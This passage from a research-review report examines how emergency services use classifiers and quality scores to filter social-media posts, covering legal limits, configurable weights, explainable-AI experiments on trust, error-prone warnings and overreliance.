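It also remains hard to find out where people are. One American county's emergency managers asked people who had replied online for their location, but found that many "don't want to give their information to the government".

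Purohit and colleagues suggest that emergency services could use the EU's Data Act during disasters to obtain data held by companies. They don't show that a request would deliver posts fast enough for a control room.

### Legal limits

Staff in the 2014 survey raised legal concerns. Some pointed out that photos of an accident can violate victims' right to privacy. One wanted clear rules on which employees may publish information, since disclosing some of it is a crime. Another asked whether a WhatsApp message counts as an official order. In the first round of ESI interviews, an incident commander feared that citizens "could feel monitored" if authorities watched their posts.

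An agency's own rules can be just as restrictive. One American practitioner told Purohit and colleagues that agency policy prevented staff from deleting a graphic video posted in reply to one of their messages. The video stayed there for weeks as the only reply. Another said that state policy did not allow any use of social media.

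## Explanations and trust

ESI showed users only whether an alert's quality was high, middle or low. To calculate this rating, it used more than 30 indicators to score five criteria: believability, completeness, relevancy, timeliness and understandability. Each criterion's score was a weighted average of its indicators, and ESI then took a weighted average of the five scores.

Changing the weights can reverse a ranking. Suppose a post's score depends only on its author's reputation and its timeliness. A resident with few followers posts from the scene of a fire and scores 0.1 for reputation and 0.9 for timeliness. A press office's post from hours ago scores 0.9 and 0.2. If reputation has 70% of the weight, the press office's post ranks higher, by 0.69 to 0.34. If timeliness has 70%, the resident's post ranks higher, by 0.66 to 0.41. ESI's users could see neither the weights nor the separate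 scores, so those who noticed that official accounts outranked eyewitnesses could not find out why.

Kaufhold and colleagues report that 20 participants saw some benefit in the quality score. Eight called the benefit huge, eight moderate and four small. But several participants wanted to set the criteria themselves, because each organisation has its own idea of quality. One didn't think the number of followers mattered much. Two wanted to name trusted users, such as expert groups or people connected with THW (the German federal relief agency), and have those users' posts automatically count as high quality.

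Participants disagreed about who should make these settings. One doubted that ordinary users could do it and preferred to leave it to the system's administrator. Another wanted the system to learn from what users already knew about particular authors.

### A simple tool or an adjustable one

In response, Kaufhold and colleagues proposed a white-box representation, which shows users how a filter reaches its results and lets them adjust it. ESI would show the detailed quality scores on request, let staff change the weights, and show how many posts each filter had removed. Some participants had asked for these counts because they suspected that ESI was discarding too much.

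The other proposal, "usable configurability", means that staff can adjust a complicated system without finding it hard to use, but these two aims conflict. After the first round of interviews, the team had summed up a key requirement as "Keep it simple on the UI [user interface] and complex in the back-end". Six participants in the second round praised ESI's simplicity. A screen with 30 sliders would have removed that simplicity, and nobody has time during a warehouse fire to work out how much weight to give readability.

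An administrator could prepare a few settings, perhaps one that favours eyewitnesses and one that favours confirmed reports, and let the dispatcher choose. Someone would still have to check that the new weights worked better than the old ones. For example, giving more weight to pictures might also rank old photographs of other disasters higher.

Kaufhold and colleagues did not build or test a white-box version of ESI. Their evidence that such a version would make users more willing to accept algorithms came from research on education.

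### What a filter can reveal

SMO's live display estimates a classifier's overall accuracy. While labelling, users can see whether more labels still help, and an estimate that stays low may alert them to inconsistent labelling. But if a user has labelled 250 posts and the system has held back 50 of them for the estimate, the estimate could easily be ten percentage points too high or too low by chance. The display also does not show which posts the classifier gets wrong, or whether most of its mistakes are missed reports.

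A list of important features shows roughly what a classifier has learned. The 148 features of the faster flood classifier included the German words for water level and alarm level, which any flood expert would expect. If the name of one flooded town were near the top, a user might suspect that the classifier would do badly in a flood elsewhere. However, the list doesn't show whether a word counts for or against a post. Given the labelling rules, the word for donation probably counts against it, but a user would have to guess this.

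Neither display explains why the classifier rejected a particular post. In their 2020 paper on SMO, Kaufhold and colleagues proposed adding such explanations but did not build them. Methods that show people why a model gave a particular output are called explainable AI. One widely used method, LIME, makes many small changes to a text, such as removing words, and records how the model's score changes.

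Suppose a resident writes "no more donations please, we need people with shovels at the dyke", and the classifier rejects the post. If the display highlighted "donations" as the reason, a user would spot the mistake at once, but only if they looked at the rejected post. Explanations of single posts, like SMO's corrections, would therefore help more with false alarms than with missed reports.

### Does an explanation create trust?

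In his 2024 review, Kaufhold argues that emergency managers can trust algorithms in life-threatening situations only if they understand how the algorithms learn and make decisions. He expects explainable AI to help them understand this, and so improve their acceptance and trust. His expectation assumes that explanations lead to understanding and that understanding leads to trust.

PEASEC's study of computer emergency response teams, which deal with cyberattacks, gives some idea of what professionals think. Kaufhold, Riebe and colleagues (2024), in *‘We Do Not Have the Capacity to Monitor All Media’*, interviewed staff, mostly from teams run by German states, and had 25 people try a dashboard that combined security advisories, software vulnerability reports and social media posts. As in the ESI trials, some participants wanted posts from a list of trusted experts to stand out. They thought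 algorithms that assess credibility could be useful but could not replace their own checks, even with explanations. The team never finished its credibility algorithm, so participants were commenting on a proposal and not a working tool.

Participants already used CVSS, a standard rating of how severe a software vulnerability is, with a public formula. One participant thought the formula had no empirical or formal justification, but felt unable to ignore a high score because "I could never argue in front of a secretary of state" that the vulnerability wasn't so severe. People can evidently see how a score works, distrust it and follow it anyway, because they would have to defend ignoring it. A control room officer might likewise have to defend dismissing a "high quality" alert.

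Researchers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, outside PEASEC, tested explanations directly. Bezzaoui, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI for online disinformation detection*, showed 344 people an online discussion about new vaccines, in which a tool had flagged two of six comments as disinformation. One group saw only the flags. Another could click to read why the tool had flagged a comment, and a third also saw how confident the tool was. Participants answered questions on a scale from 1 to 7, with these median results:

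| Version | Easy to understand | Trust in the tool | Agreement with its classifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags only | 5.00 | 5.17 | 6.00 |
| Flags and explanations | 5.00 | 4.58 | 5.00 |
| Flags, explanations and confidence | 5.00 | 4.67 | 5.00 |

Explanations did not raise trust, and they clearly reduced agreement. They may also have reduced trust, but this is less certain. Bezzaoui and colleagues describe the difference in trust between the first two groups as significant, but their table gives a p-value of 0.14, which is not significant. That value is probably wrong, because the test statistic printed beside it corresponds to a p-value of about 0.02. Even so, the difference was no longer significant once they controlled for age, general willingness to trust and other personal characteristics.

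The first column matters most for Kaufhold's argument because people who could read explanations did not find the tool any easier to understand. This is evidence against the assumption that explanations lead to understanding, but the experiment can't show whether people who really understood a tool would trust it more.

### When the tool makes mistakes

PEASEC's 2026 experiment on errors came out of NEBULA, a project on detecting misinformation. According to PEASEC, the project's researchers hoped to build trust in fact-checking tools through transparent indicators, which are clues that a post may be unreliable, such as dramatic music or conspiratorial hashtags.

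Hartwig, Biselli and colleagues (2026), in *From TikTok to Telegram*, showed 1,004 people in the United States 18 posts each, in imitations of TikTok, Telegram or X. Half the posts contained misinformation. Some participants saw only the posts, while others also saw one of five interventions, including professional fact-checks, notes written by other users, and indicators. Everyone rated how accurate each post seemed.

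When the interventions made no mistakes, fact-checks and indicators led people to rate misinformation as significantly less accurate. Notes from other users had a weaker effect. None of the interventions significantly reduced people's willingness to share misinformation.

Other participants saw versions with errors, in which three of the nine false posts had no warning and two accurate posts had one. With the indicators, the three false posts also carried a message that they were probably accurate. The interventions with errors had no significant effect on accuracy ratings, and participants found them less helpful and more annoying.

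Five errors in 18 posts is an error rate of 28%. Hartwig and colleagues set this rate higher than that of recent detection systems so that participants would notice the errors, but it is close to the error rates of ESI's two classifiers.

Part of the loss may have occurred because some false posts carried no warning. If a third of the false posts have none, the average effect across all of them will shrink even when people trust the remaining warnings as much as before. The errors may also have made people distrust the correct warnings. Comparing ratings only for posts that carried a correct warning in both versions would show whether this happened.

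### From social media users to control rooms

In both experiments, members of the public judged whether posts were true, but a dispatcher has to judge whether a post is useful. Under PEASEC's definition, even a false rumour can be relevant. The participants also used the tools only once, with nothing at stake, whereas a dispatcher might use a filter for months and learn from crews on the ground which alerts had been right.

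Errors are more dangerous in a control room than on TikTok. Someone who sees a mistaken warning on TikTok can still read the post and disagree, but staff who rely on a relevance filter usually never see the posts it has removed. They may therefore go on trusting a filter that misses many relevant posts.

We can therefore infer little about emergency services from the size of the effects. There is still reason for caution, because these carefully designed explanations and warnings failed to help under some conditions. PEASEC would need to test explanations with dispatchers before assuming that the explanations improve decisions.

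### Trusting a tool and relying on it correctly

More trust in a classifier doesn't always lead to better decisions. ESI's fire classifier sorted about 73 of every 100 posts correctly, so staff who always followed it would do the same. If explanations led them to overrule it on 20 posts, correctly on 15 and wrongly on five, they would get about 83 right while agreeing with the classifier on only 80. They might well report lower trust in a questionnaire, even though their decisions had improved.

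The fall in agreement that Bezzaoui and colleagues found could thus be good or bad. They acknowledge that explanations may have prompted people to examine the classifications more critically, which can be desirable. But they did not compare correct flags with wrong ones, so the result doesn't show whether people's judgement improved. An experiment with dispatchers would have to count how often they followed the classifier when it was right and when it was wrong. It should also measure time, since an explanation that takes 20 seconds to read could take more time than it saves.

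Overreliance is a central concern of *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025), a research review by SAPEA, a consortium of European academies. The European Commission's emergency response centre requested the review, and Reuter was one of the working group's eight members. The group warns that people who trust AI too much may make poor decisions and gradually lose their own skills. It cites medical research in which less experienced people accepted an AI system's suggestions faster and more often than experienced practitioners did. Experienced dispatchers might also be harder to mislead, although many know far more about emergency calls than about social media.

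According to SAPEA's working group, overconfidence arises when users don't know whether a model suits the task, how reliable its output is, or how to change or reverse what it suggests. The group does not attribute it to a shortage of explanations. This account is more practical than Kaufhold's, because a dispatcher can learn when a classifier is likely to fail without understanding how a random forest works. For SMO, a notice that the classifier was trained only on tweets about one flood in 2013 might be more useful than a list of 148 features.

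The working group recommends such notices on when not to use a system, along with displays of uncertainty and clear rules for overruling the system. It also recommends that organisations keep records of decisions and rehearse what to do when the system fails. These recommendations are sensible, but they come from a rapid review that took less than six months and drew partly on other fields. In a case study on disinformation, the same publication cites earlier work by Reuter and a co-author to support the claim that transparent explanations increase trust. The Karlsruhe results show that this claim doesn't always hold.

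SAPEA considers AI well suited to processing large amounts of data, including social media posts, in common types of disaster, but poorly suited to new situations and moral choices. *On the Role of AI in Emergency and Crisis Management*, a notice from emergenCITY, a research centre where Reuter is deputy coordinator, also stresses that people must remain responsible for ethically difficult decisions.

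A classifier can apply any cut-off for relevance, but the emergency service has to choose it and answer for the consequences. A stricter cut-off leaves staff with fewer posts to read but makes them miss more relevant reports.
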